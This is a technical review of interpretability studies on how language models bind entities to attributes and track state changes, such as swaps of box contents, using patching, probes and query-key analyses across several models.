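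They scored the predictions with Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 if two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The full formula averaged 0.95. A formula that used only order, giving all the probability to the group at $i_P$, scored 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

The researchers also removed or changed parts of the formula:

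| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but with a sharp positional signal | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred positional signal only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
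| Sharp positional signal only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The positional signal matters in every column. The lexical signal hardly matters when the answer comes first, and the reflexive signal hardly matters when the answer comes last.

Order is more useful than the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 suggests. The version that scored 0.44 assumes that the model never confuses neighbouring groups, and the measure lowers the score for confident predictions that are wrong. When the positional signal can blur across neighbouring groups, order alone averages about 0.76. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from describing that signal better, and the rest comes from the other two mechanisms.

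The formula only adds the signals together, so it also leaves out how they strengthen or suppress each other. With a fit of 0.95, these interactions can't have a large effect on the average answer. The full formula did about as well on a sports task and for qwen2.5-7b-it, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.95. In the Qwen model, blurred order alone reached similarities of 0.77 to 0.87, so the balance between the mechanisms differs from model to model.

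### Longer texts and other models

Lists of short clauses are much tidier than ordinary text, so the researchers inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. In gemma-2-2b-it on the box task, the balance of mechanisms hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism became weaker, while the positional one became slightly stronger but less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Varying the wording of the clauses made little difference.

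The researchers suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models tend to use information in the middle of a long text less well than information near its start or end. The pattern only partly matches that effect, because the positional signal failed from the second group up to about the halfway point and was stronger after that.

Enouen and Galhotra's *Shifting Mechanisms* repeated the main patching experiment on 22 models, again with twenty groups. In the nine models from the original study, the positional mechanism accounted for 24 to 46 percent of answers, averaged over all tasks and places in the list. In each of these models, this was a larger share than that of the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. Another 22 to 36 percent of answers fitted none of the mechanisms, as one would expect if a blurred order signal often leads to a neighbouring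 group. In newer models that encode token positions differently from layer to layer, the lexical or reflexive mechanism accounted for the most answers, so the positional mechanism does not lead in all transformers.

All of these tests put each group's items in one clause. Dai and colleagues, who found the grid of entities and relations, note that it's still unknown whether the same mechanisms work when a text spreads several facts about each person across different sentences.

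### Order and names inside queries and keys

In most of these experiments, the researchers replaced whole residual streams and inferred from the model's answers that attention had matched a pointer with an address. Lee and colleagues looked for this match directly in the queries and keys of single attention heads. Their method relies on the difference between matching and non-matching query-key pairs.

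They gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct 3,000 prompts with nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" They then selected the nine attention heads that attended to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time. The query came from the last token of the prompt, and the keys came from the boxes' letters.

For the order signal, the matching key came from the box at the same place in the list as the object in the question, and the other keys came from the remaining boxes. The matching box also holds the jam, so a lexical address could contribute to the difference between the matching key and the others. The researchers asked about the same object in every prompt and moved it around the list. They then tested the result on questions about other objects, where directions that encode only "jam" would be of little use.

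For the lexical signal, each prompt had a copy in which another object, such as a pen, replaced the jam in both the story and the question. The box and its place in the list stayed the same. The query about jam could then be compared with the box's key when the box holds jam and with its key when the box holds a pen.

Lee and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to count the directions that account for 99 percent of the squared size of the difference for each signal. Out of the 128 dimensions of a key, the order signal usually needed 2 or 3 and the lexical signal 9 or 10. These numbers levelled off as they added objects, so a longer list doesn't seem to need a new dimension for each place. If many places share two or three dimensions, neighbouring places may lie close together, which could contribute to the blur that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues didn't test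 this.

When projected onto the order directions, queries and keys both formed clusters by place in the list, and the query clusters lined up with the key clusters, as expected if "fourth" in the pointer matches "fourth" in the address.

To find out whether the heads use these directions, the researchers exchanged part of two keys. If $k_a$ is the key of the correct box, $k_b$ the key of another box, and $P$ projects onto the directions for order or for the object, the new keys are

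$$\tilde{k}_a = k_a + P(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde{k}_b = k_b + P(k_a - k_b).$$

The exchange changes only the addresses, not the query or the values. In 1,000 test prompts, exchanging either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging the same number of random directions had a negligible effect. The researchers report a similar experiment on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

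This is more direct evidence than a patch to the residual stream, because it shows that single heads match both kinds of pointer with their addresses at the same time. But the researchers measured where the heads attended, not what the model answered, so the experiment doesn't show how much these heads contribute to the answer. The researchers also didn't look for a reflexive signal, which the model needs less in their prompts because the box comes last in its clause.

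Attention scores are linear in the query, so Lee and colleagues could also split each score into a part from order, a part from the object's name and a remainder. In their example head, the name contributed more than order, although this may only be because the name has more dimensions. The remainder was sizeable, and their method can't identify what it consists of because it finds only features specified in advance. The method also had trouble separating features in small trained heads that had too few dimensions for all of them, because the features shared directions. The remainder could therefore be another kind of reference, or a part of the order and name signals that the method missed.

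## Swapping the contents of boxes

In the experiments so far, a fact stays true once the text has stated it. Suppose instead that a text says a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T, then says "Swap the items of Box S and Box R." After the swap, Box R contains the sock.

In a transformer, later text doesn't change the activations at earlier tokens, so the activations at "rabbit" and "sock" in the first sentence are the same whether or not a swap follows. A model that rewrites the whole state therefore has to write the new version at the swap sentence or later, either by copying the objects there or by storing a new reference for every box. A model can instead leave the original facts where they are, keep a record of the swap, and redirect the reference when a question comes.

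Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, call the first strategy a global state update and the second retrieval-conditioned rebinding. They tested four instruction-tuned models: Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B. Their account uses binding IDs, the shared tags on an entity and its attribute. Box R and the rabbit have ID 0, Box S and the sock have ID 1, and Box T and the toy have ID 2. A swap of the boxes with IDs $i$ and $j$ leaves all these tags alone and adds a rule for reading them:

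$$\rho_{i,j}(i)=j, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(j)=i, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(k)=k \ \text{ for every other ID } k.$$

When asked about Box R, the model starts from ID 0. The rule changes this to ID 1, and the model retrieves the object with that ID, the sock, from the sentence that first mentioned it.

### Following the boxes and the sock

To see which strategy the models use, Oh and Demberg first traced where the information travels. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in the box asked about, the box it swaps contents with, or the object in the answer. Then they patched the residual stream from one prompt into the other, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how often this restored the first prompt's answer.

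In Gemma2-9B, information about the object moved from its original mention to the end of the prompt in later layers, without passing through the boxes' labels. Information about the two boxes took a longer route. Patching their first mentions had little effect on the answer, but patching from the swap sentence onwards affected it. These results count against the idea that the model copies "sock" to Box R in the swap sentence and reads it from there later.

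The model could still be rewriting only references, such as by noting that Box R now goes with ID 1 and Box S with ID 0. To test this, Oh and Demberg patched the full stop after the swap sentence and asked about each of the three boxes in turn. If the full stop held the complete new state, the patch should have shifted the answers for all three, but it affected only the box in the original question. The same patch at the final colon had a stronger and more consistent effect for every box. So the model has some information about the swap before the question arrives, but seems to apply it mainly afterwards. The test isn't conclusive, because a rewritten state could also be spread over the words "Box S" and "Box R" in the swap sentence, which this patch leaves unchanged. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra swap as a distractor.

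### The rebinding circuit

Next they used path patching to find the attention heads involved, working backwards from the output. They took the four groups of heads in Llama-7B's circuit for unchanging boxes as a guide to what each group might do, and added a group for the swap. Information flows through the table from top to bottom:

| Group | Proposed role | Heads left in Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
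| E, binding anchor | Writes the box's binding information at its label | 0 |
| D, swap position transmitter | Passes this information along the swap sentence | 1 |
| C, position updater | Attends to the box whose binding now applies | 9 |
| B, dereferencer | Brings the updated binding to the final colon | 17 |
| A, answer retriever | Attends to "sock" and raises its score | 11 |

Despite its name, the dereferencer group supplies the pointer in this account, and the answer retrievers follow it.

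The search began with a fixed number of heads per group, 145 in all, and Oh and Demberg then removed those that contributed less than 1 percent. To test what remained, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They counted an answer as correct if the right object scored higher than the other objects in the boxes, so guessing among three would give 0.33. The comparison used random sets with the same number of heads:

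| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

Accuracy overstates how complete the circuits are. In Gemma2-9B, the right object led by an average of 8.87 logits (a logit is a word's score before the softmax) in the full model but only 2.76 in the circuit, so heads outside the circuit must contribute a good deal to the model's confidence. The start of the chain is also uncertain. No binding anchors remained in the circuits for Gemma2-9B or Llama3.2-3B, perhaps because the residual stream already holds the information these heads would supply.

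### Changing where the heads read

A head that selects an address should affect the answer through where it reads. To test this, Oh and Demberg copied only the attention weights at the final colon from one prompt to another. The heads kept the receiving prompt's values, so the copied weights could change where the heads read but not the words at those positions.

In the prompt that supplied the weights, Box S comes first and holds an egg, and Box R comes second and holds a tree. After the swap, Box R holds the egg, the first object in the text. In the original prompt, the first object is the rabbit. Copying the weights of the dereferencer heads raised the rabbit's logit by 6.79 in Gemma2-9B. "Rabbit" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the result resembles the "beer" outcome in the story of Bob and Carla. The same patch on the answer retrievers raised the rabbit's logit by 2.17.

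As a control, the researchers changed the objects but kept the boxes in their original order. The answer in the supplying prompt was again the egg, but it now appeared where the sock had been in the original prompt. Copying the dereferencers' weights from this prompt changed the egg's logit by only 0.26.

The control was easy to pass because attention weights only determine how much a head reads from each position, and the original prompt contains no egg to read. A small change shows that the patch doesn't raise the scores of objects indiscriminately, but it couldn't have revealed that these heads also carry content. The 6.79 is better evidence because it required the heads to read from a specific different position.

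Copying the dereferencers' weights also favoured the rabbit in Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B, but not in Llama3.2-3B. In all three models, unlike in Gemma2-9B, copying the answer retrievers' weights raised the egg's logit and lowered the rabbit's. Oh and Demberg take this as a sign that the group retrieves content. It's hard to see how weights alone could bring in a word that isn't in the prompt, so this result needs another explanation.

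### Why shifting both the query and the keys should cancel

The attention patches show that where these heads read affects the answer, but they don't show what makes the heads read there. If a head matches a binding ID in its query with the same ID in a key, changing either ID should redirect the head, and changing both so that they still match should return it to its original position.

Oh and Demberg tested this in the dereferencer heads. From 100 prompts with random words, they computed each head's mean query at the colon for every ID that the answer could have, $\mu^Q(k)$. They also computed the mean key at the box and object tokens with that ID, $\mu^K(k)$. As in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, the differences between these averages should mainly represent a change of ID:

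$$\Delta^Q(i\to j)=\mu^Q(j)-\mu^Q(i), \qquad \Delta^K(i\to j)=\mu^K(j)-\mu^K(i).$$

In the example, the query after the swap asks for ID 1, the sock's. The table shows what should happen if the researchers exchange IDs 0 and 1 on one side or both:

| Shift | ID in the query | ID in the rabbit's key | ID in the sock's key | Head should read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | sock |
| Query | 0 | 0 | 1 | rabbit |
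| Keys | 1 | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | sock |

The last row matters most, because damage to a head would be unlikely to cancel in this way. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap of IDs used the same logic but changed whole activations in the text, while the change here is inside the two vectors that attention compares.

The researchers measured the attention paid to the rabbit's pair divided by the attention paid to the sock's pair, and took the change in the logarithm of this ratio. Positive numbers mean that attention moved towards the other pair, as the first two shifts should make it do:

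| Model | Random direction | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

Gemma2-9B behaved as predicted. Shifting the query multiplied the ratio by about 14, shifting the keys multiplied it by about 8, and shifting both left it almost unchanged.

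The effect on the model's answer is less clear-cut. Shifting the query raised the rabbit's logit by 4.25 relative to the sock's, and shifting the keys raised it by 3.51. Both shifts together still raised it by 1.57, compared with 0.48 for a random direction, so the cancellation is incomplete at the output. The right answer leads by 8.87 on average, so a gain of 4.25 usually wouldn't overturn it. Even in the heads themselves, shifting the query switched the most-attended pair from the original to the other one in only 47 percent of cases.

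When the researchers shifted only the boxes' keys, attention moved by 1.92 but the logits hardly changed. Shifting only the objects' keys moved attention by 2.25 and the logits by 4.35. This makes sense if the objects' tokens supply the answer, because a head that attends to another box's label doesn't retrieve another object by doing so.

### Weak effects in Gemma3-12B and no cancellation in Llama

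Gemma3-12B showed little effect to cancel. Shifting the query changed which pair received the most attention in 4 percent of cases, fewer than the 8 percent for a random direction. Oh and Demberg say the model shows a weaker version of the same pattern, with the strongest effect from the query. Their figures don't quite support this, since the objects' keys alone moved attention by 0.87. The choice of heads may explain the weak effects. This model's dereferencer group has 29 heads, spread from the first layers to nearly the last, and averaging over heads with different functions would dilute a match that only a few of them make.

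The Llama models fail the test more clearly. Shifting their keys redirected attention, but shifting their queries did not, and shifting both left attention on the wrong pair. Errors on the task don't explain this in Llama3.2-3B, where the combined shift moved attention by 1.73 on the questions the model answered correctly, compared with 1.69 on all questions.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry binding information mainly in their keys. But the keys alone can't determine which object a head retrieves. The tokens in the first three sentences come before the swap and the question, so their keys are the same whichever box the question names. If a head at the colon retrieves "sock" after one question and "toy" after another, its query must have changed.

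There are two likely ways to reconcile this with the results. The relevant part of the query might not lie along the difference between the mean queries, a limitation Oh and Demberg acknowledge. Or the dereferencer heads might not be the ones that choose among the objects. In the proposed circuit, the answer retrievers make that choice, so their queries and keys would be a more direct place to look for the match. Queries and keys did line up by order in the heads that Lee and colleagues studied in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. But the intervention changed only the keys, so it doesn't show that changing the query would have redirected the heads.

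So far, the cancellation test supports pointer matching in one of four models. The other three results don't refute it, because the test can fail even when a model does match pointers with addresses. But without a positive result, the attention patches in Llama3.1-8B, for example, are evidence that the model selects an address, not evidence of how it selects one.

### Putting, removing and moving objects

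In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied three operations other than swaps, using seven boxes and instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Some linear probes trained on the last token of the prompt had to predict which box each object was in, and others only whether an object was in the box that the question named. For objects mentioned in the text, the first kind stayed below 30 percent accuracy in CodeLlama-13B (chance was about 12 percent), while the second reached nearly 90 percent (chance was about 50 percent).

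The model could still track all the boxes elsewhere in the text, so the researchers also probed the box labels in the operations, where a model that updated as it read could store each box's current contents. These probes found 29 percent of the objects actually in the box, and 13 percent of the objects they named were right. At the last token, the figures were 63 and 57 percent. The model thus seems to assemble a box's contents mainly after the question has named the box.

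The models' poor performance limits what one can infer from this. With the prompts used for probing, CodeLlama-13B gave a box's exact contents in 5.1 percent of cases after one relevant operation, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 28.8 percent. Many of CodeLlama's errors involved empty boxes, which have no natural answer when the prompt ends in "contains the". Llama-3.1-70B reached 91.3 percent when the prompt included two worked examples.

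Each operation also seems to work differently. When a new object goes into a box, CodeLlama-13B uses a circuit like the one for the original list. The heads that send the position and fetch the object overlap with those in the original circuit, and the order information occupies the same subspace. The new object gets its own address at its own token, so nothing at the old token has to change.

For removals, Tang and colleagues found a tag on the object's token in the "Remove" sentence that makes the model less likely to name that object. Erasing the tag there brought the object back into the answer, but erasing the corresponding information at the box's label didn't. The tag apparently applies to the object whichever box it is in. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, nothing should change, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 percent of cases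 and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent. The researchers couldn't find the heads that act on this tag, so it's unclear whether removal involves any pointer.

These results agree with Oh and Demberg's on the main point, that the models don't keep a complete, updated list of what is where. But a sentence that moves the apple names it again, so the model could fetch the word from there. The swap sentence names only boxes, so the model has to get from one box to the other before it can find the object. This makes the swap a better test of whether the model can redirect a reference.

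### Permutations composed along the sequence

Transformers can also learn to combine updates as they read. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of up to 100 permutations of three or five objects. A permutation is any rearrangement, the simplest being a swap of two objects. After each permutation, the model had to output the current order of all the objects.

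The models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements in groups. Take the order ABC. Swapping the first two objects gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. The two steps together amount to a single rearrangement, in which the first object goes to the end and the others move up. A model can work this out without knowing what A, B and C are. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at step $t$, position $t$ after layer $\ell$ ideally holds

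$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1}\cdots a_t,$$

the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ steps. This covers two steps after one layer, four after two layers and eight after three, so 100 steps need about seven layers. The calculation resembles Oh and Demberg's remapping rule, but the model works out the combined rule at every position along the way instead of waiting for a question.

To test for this algorithm, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the activations for the first few positions at one layer. They had to restore exponentially more positions in deeper layers to recover the original answer, as expected if later positions had already combined the earlier steps in ever larger groups. They found no evidence that the models simulate the sequence one step at a time. Some models used a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps is even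 or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combines steps in groups to find the right order among the rest. Both versions worked on sequences up to about the training length but failed quickly beyond it.

Li and colleagues caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient evidence of the algorithms. They also leave open whether models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

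### What the task and the training contribute

Tang and colleagues suggest that their models behaved differently because the text contained the answers and each operation named the object it affected. A model can then collect the relevant sentences when the question comes. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and Demberg's swap sentence names no objects, and their models still seemed to process the swap only when the question came.

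The training objective offers a more general reason. Li and colleagues' models had to give the complete order after every step, so the next question was always predictable and computing its answer early was always useful. A model trained on ordinary text rarely gets such regular feedback. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, varied how often a model gets this feedback. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base on Python sessions in which 64 commands rearranged the values of five variables and print statements revealed some of the results. As the gap between print statements grew from one command to four, the model quickly lost the ability to track swaps. With arbitrary permutations, it failed whenever there was any gap. This supports the training explanation, but it shows only that a small transformer didn't learn to track the state, not which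 mechanism it used instead.

The number of swaps also matters, because a single swap doesn't require a model to combine anything. Suppose a second swap follows, between Box R and Box T, and the question is about Box T. The model has to apply the latest swap first, which turns ID 2 into ID 0, and then the earlier one, which turns ID 0 into ID 1, so the answer is the sock. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a model that waits until the question to trace the swaps needs more layers for every relevant swap, while one that combines swaps in groups needs only one more layer each time the number of relevant swaps doubles. An experiment could separate the effect of the task from that of the training by testing the same pretrained model on one, two, four and eight relevant swaps, before and after training it to report every intermediate state.

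Current models do fail on long chains. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) places swaps of variables in the hardest of four classes of updates, and the open pretrained models it tested failed completely on that class. Even models that can reason in text before they answer have trouble. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, including swaps of parcels among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40 (nine of Opus's other responses ran out of space). Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly.

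Old facts left in place can also be returned as wrong answers. When Guo and colleagues repeatedly gave one variable a new value, Qwen2.5-7B returned an outdated value in 331 of its 333 errors. To find the cause, they studied Pythia-160M, a small model that makes the same kind of mistake. They replaced selected inputs to one head's keys with those from a successful run, which closed 75 percent of the gap between the scores in the failed and successful runs. Replacing random inputs from the same layers closed 6 percent. The head's values still passed on whatever the head attended to, so these errors seem to arise when an old address matches the query too well.

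## Models in which the attribute itself is copied forward

In most of the pretrained models described so far, an attribute stays at its source position until a question appears. But in the multiple-choice task, tulu-13b copied each option's letter onto the option's word. More detailed evidence of copying comes from small transformers trained on a single task, where researchers can trace content from token to token and test the effect of changing the training.

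Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts with two lists. The first list pairs colours with shapes, and the second pairs the same shapes with items, usually in another order:

- First list: red circle, green triangle, blue square
- Second list: square, item 2; triangle, item 5; circle, item 9
- Question: green

The answer is item 5. The prompt doesn't link green to item 5 directly, so the network has to connect them through the triangle.

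The researchers wanted to explain why the vision-language versions of Qwen models find facts in plain text better than the text-only versions do. They trained four networks on text alone, with at most eight objects per list, then continued training with pictures of coloured shapes in place of the first list, and finally reintroduced the text version.

### Three circuits for the same question

To classify the networks' retrieval, Buzeta and colleagues used the patching test from *Mixing Mechanisms*, which distinguishes positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval. The text-only networks used positional retrieval almost exclusively. After image training, the networks relied mainly on lexical retrieval, which the researchers call symbolic, since "lexical" is a poor name for matching a patch of colour in a picture.

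They then used attention knockouts to find out which tokens need to read from which others, and linear probes to find out what each token holds. The text-only networks work like this:

1. "Green" in the question attends to "green" in the first list and copies its place, "second". The answer token, which comes next, takes over this place.
2. "Triangle" in the second list attends to "triangle" in the first list and also copies "second". "Item 5" takes over this place from the triangle beside it.
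3. The answer token looks for the item that holds "second", and finds item 5.

No token ever holds both "green" and "triangle". The two words are connected only because they lead to the same place in the first list.

The image-trained networks do join them. In both of their circuits, the triangle's token in the first list copies "green" from the token before it. The circuits then differ. In the colour-key circuit, "triangle" in the second list attends to the earlier triangle and copies "green" from it, and "item 5" then copies "green" from the triangle beside it. The answer token, which has "green" from the question, attends to the item that holds the same colour.

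In the shape-key circuit, "item 5" copies only "triangle" from its neighbour. In the question, "green" attends to the first-list shape that holds "green" and copies "triangle" from it. The answer token then attends to the item that holds "triangle".

| Token | Positional circuit | Colour-key circuit | Shape-key circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Triangle" in the first list | Takes in no colour | Takes in "green" | Takes in "green" |
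| "Triangle" in the second list | Fetches "second" | Fetches "green" | Fetches nothing |
| "Item 5" | Receives "second" | Receives "green" | Receives "triangle" |
| "Green" in the question | Fetches "second" | Fetches nothing | Fetches "triangle" |
| What the answer token matches | Place | Colour | Shape |

The knockout and probe results are both consistent with these routes. Blocking the shapes from reading the colours in the first list did little harm to the text-only networks but damaged the image-trained ones. Blocking the question's colour from reading the first list mattered in the positional and shape-key circuits, where the question has to look something up in that list. In the text-only networks, probes could decode places at the tokens that pass places on, but not the colour at the shape's token. In the colour-key circuit, the colour became decodable at the shape in the first list,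 then at the shape in the second list and at the item.

Replacing only the colour at the triangle's token and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test than either method. All the text-only runs developed the positional circuit, while all the image-trained runs developed one of the other two. Which one depended on the run's random starting point and on the image encoder, the network that turns a picture into tokens.

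The colour-key circuit fully copies the colour forward. "Green" reaches item 5 before the question arrives, so the network doesn't have to go back to "green" in the first list. But it still has to fetch the answer, which is the item, from its source position, using the copied colour as the address. The shape-key circuit copies the colour by only one token and then uses two lookbacks in a row. This is much like the double pointer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, except that the circuit's pointers hold a colour and a shape instead of places in an order.

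### Lists longer than those in training

Buzeta and colleagues then tested the networks on text with up to 32 objects. They suspected that image training might help simply because a picture takes up many tokens (196 for one of the encoders), which gets a network used to positions far along in a sequence. So they also trained networks with 100 meaningless tokens between neighbouring pairs, which the networks couldn't attend to. Buzeta and colleagues give these averages for lists longer than eight:

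| Training | Accuracy (percent) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2 | 4.0 |
| Text with noise tokens | 57.5 | 6.8 |
| Images, then text | 69.5 | 3.3 |
| Images, then text with noise tokens | 83.6 | 2.1 |

The noise tokens made the text-only networks slightly more lexical, but they remained mainly positional. The researchers conclude that longer sequences explain part of the gain and that images account for the rest by changing how the network binds. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position doesn't help predict its colour. The later conference version of *Seeing to Generalize* also credits other biases built into the image encoders.

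The comparison between 37.2 and 69.5 percent overstates the effect of image training. Image training started from networks that had already trained with noise tokens, so their 57.5 percent is a fairer baseline than the 37.2 percent of the plain text-only networks. That leaves a gap of 12 points, which is only about 1.6 times its standard error if we treat the runs as independent. The comparison between 57.5 and 83.6 percent is more convincing, since noise training was the last stage for both groups and the gap is more than three times its standard error.

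The image-trained networks also had extra text training on an easier task, naming the shape that goes with a colour or the colour that goes with a shape. This training began before the image stage and continued during it. The task directly rewards joining colours to shapes, which is what these networks turned out to do. None of the four groups had this training without the images, so we can't tell how much of the change in circuit comes from them.

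The researchers also ran the classification test on three pairs of Qwen models. The ratios below compare lexical with positional retrieval at the layer where patching had the largest effect. The accuracies are for a text task with the same two-step structure and up to 400 facts of each kind, in which the model has to find out where the person who likes oranges lives.

| Model | Ratio, text version | Ratio, vision version | Accuracy, text version | Accuracy, vision version |
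|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.383 | 1.499 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 | 34.5 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.819 | 2.463 | 48.2 | 63.5 |

In all three pairs, the vision-trained model has the higher ratio, and Qwen3 has both the largest change in ratio and the largest gain in accuracy. But the ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, and only Qwen2.5 became noticeably more accurate. Even the text versions have ratios above 1, so none of these models is like the small text-only networks, which hardly used lexical retrieval.

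The evidence of copying in the Qwen models comes only from probes, because tracing the whole circuit with knockouts would have taken too much computing power. In the vision versions, the colour was easier to decode at the shape's token, first in the first list and then in the second. This pattern is expected from the colour-key circuit, but the models may not use these copies.

### Copying content or matching by content

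The image-trained networks copy colours and shapes and find the item by matching colours or shapes, while the text-only networks use places for both steps. Either difference could explain why the image-trained networks do better on long lists.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on two tasks that help separate positional from symbolic heads. In the number task, each number is how many tokens the network must go back, and after up to four jumps it reaches a letter, which is the answer. In the letter task, the input consists of pairs. The network goes from the second letter of a pair to an earlier pair that begins with that letter, and repeats this until it reaches a pair that contains a number.

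The networks copy content forward in both tasks. In the number task, suppose the last token is a 2, the token two places back is a 6, and the token six places before that is the letter "n". The network first copies "n" into the residual stream of the 6, then from there into the residual stream of the 2. To find a token's source, the network uses a distance in the number task and a matching letter in the letter task.

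The researchers then lengthened the inputs by adding symbols before the part that contains the answer. This left the path to the answer unchanged but gave the heads more irrelevant tokens to filter out. In the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to a length of 850, which is 53 times the training length. In the number task, the network hardly worked on longer inputs. So copying content isn't enough to make a network work on long inputs, and how it finds the content seems to matter more.

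They explain this with what they call discrepancy, the largest gap that a head can produce between its highest and second-highest attention scores on inputs of a given length $n$. For simple one-layer networks that carry out a single jump with rotary position embeddings, they prove the bounds

$$\Delta_{\text{position}}(n) \le \min\left\{1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{symbol}}(n) \le 1-\cos(\omega - n\theta),$$

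where $\theta$ is the angle of rotation per token and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the number of letters. Roughly speaking, a head that looks up positions has to fit all $n$ of them around one circle, so some neighbours are at most $2\pi/n$ apart, and their scores differ by at most about $2\pi^2/n^2$. A head that looks up letters has to fit only the alphabet around the circle, and this doesn't grow with the input.

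With eight letters and the angles that Urrutia and colleagues took from their trained networks (0.8 for numbers and 0.0027 for letters), the positional bound falls from 0.077 at length 16 to 0.002 at length 100, while the bound for letters falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. The letter bound would reach zero at a length of about 291, but the trained network was still over 90 percent accurate there, so the bound doesn't predict exactly the maximum length a trained network can handle. Unlike the one-layer constructions, a trained network can combine many angles and several layers.

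A distance in tokens also differs from an ordering ID, which records rank, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the positional circuit. But both have to distinguish more positions as the input grows. The positional circuit also supports the same reading because it uses words to find "green" and "triangle" in the first list and uses position only for the final match with the item, so that match is a likely weak point.

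Large models show a similar difference on one-jump versions of the tasks. Urrutia and colleagues gave these to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without letting them reason in text first. With 100 symbols, all three fell below 10 percent on the number version and stayed above 65 percent on the letter version. This fits the theory, but counting back 30 or 80 places may also be hard for other reasons.

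If the benefit comes from matching by content, some copying is necessary. For "green" to lead to the triangle, the triangle's token needs a copy of "green" as its address. But this copy has to move only one token, and the shape-key circuit does the rest of the work when the question comes. If runs with that circuit do as well on long lists as runs with the colour-key circuit, carrying the colour all the way to the item gives no extra benefit. The averages that Buzeta and colleagues report combine both kinds of run, so they don't show whether the two circuits do equally well.

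### What the surrounding words contribute in Qwen3-8B

The words around a name could also hold a copy of it in a large pretrained model. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, tested this in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They put 100 names, half of them one token long and half two, into five short prompts. In one prompt, the speaker states that Einstein is a friend and asks for the friend's name.

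They used two interventions. The first, genie-in-a-bottle, lets the last token get the name only within a chosen window of layers:

1. They run the prompt with "Einstein" up to the start of the window and save the vector at the name.
2. They put this vector into a prompt with another name, such as Messi, run the model to the end of the window, and save the vector at the last token.
3. They put this second vector into a fresh run of the Messi prompt and let the model finish its answer.

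The other words can't attend to the name at any point, so they can't pass it on to the last token. If the model answers "Einstein", the last token must have picked up the name inside the window.

With windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers, the model never recovered the name when the window lay in the first half of the network, but often did when it lay in the second half. The best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery. Two groups of layers contributed most, one around layer 20 and one near the end, while the layers around 24 contributed less. The name therefore reaches the last token late, as expected from a lookback.

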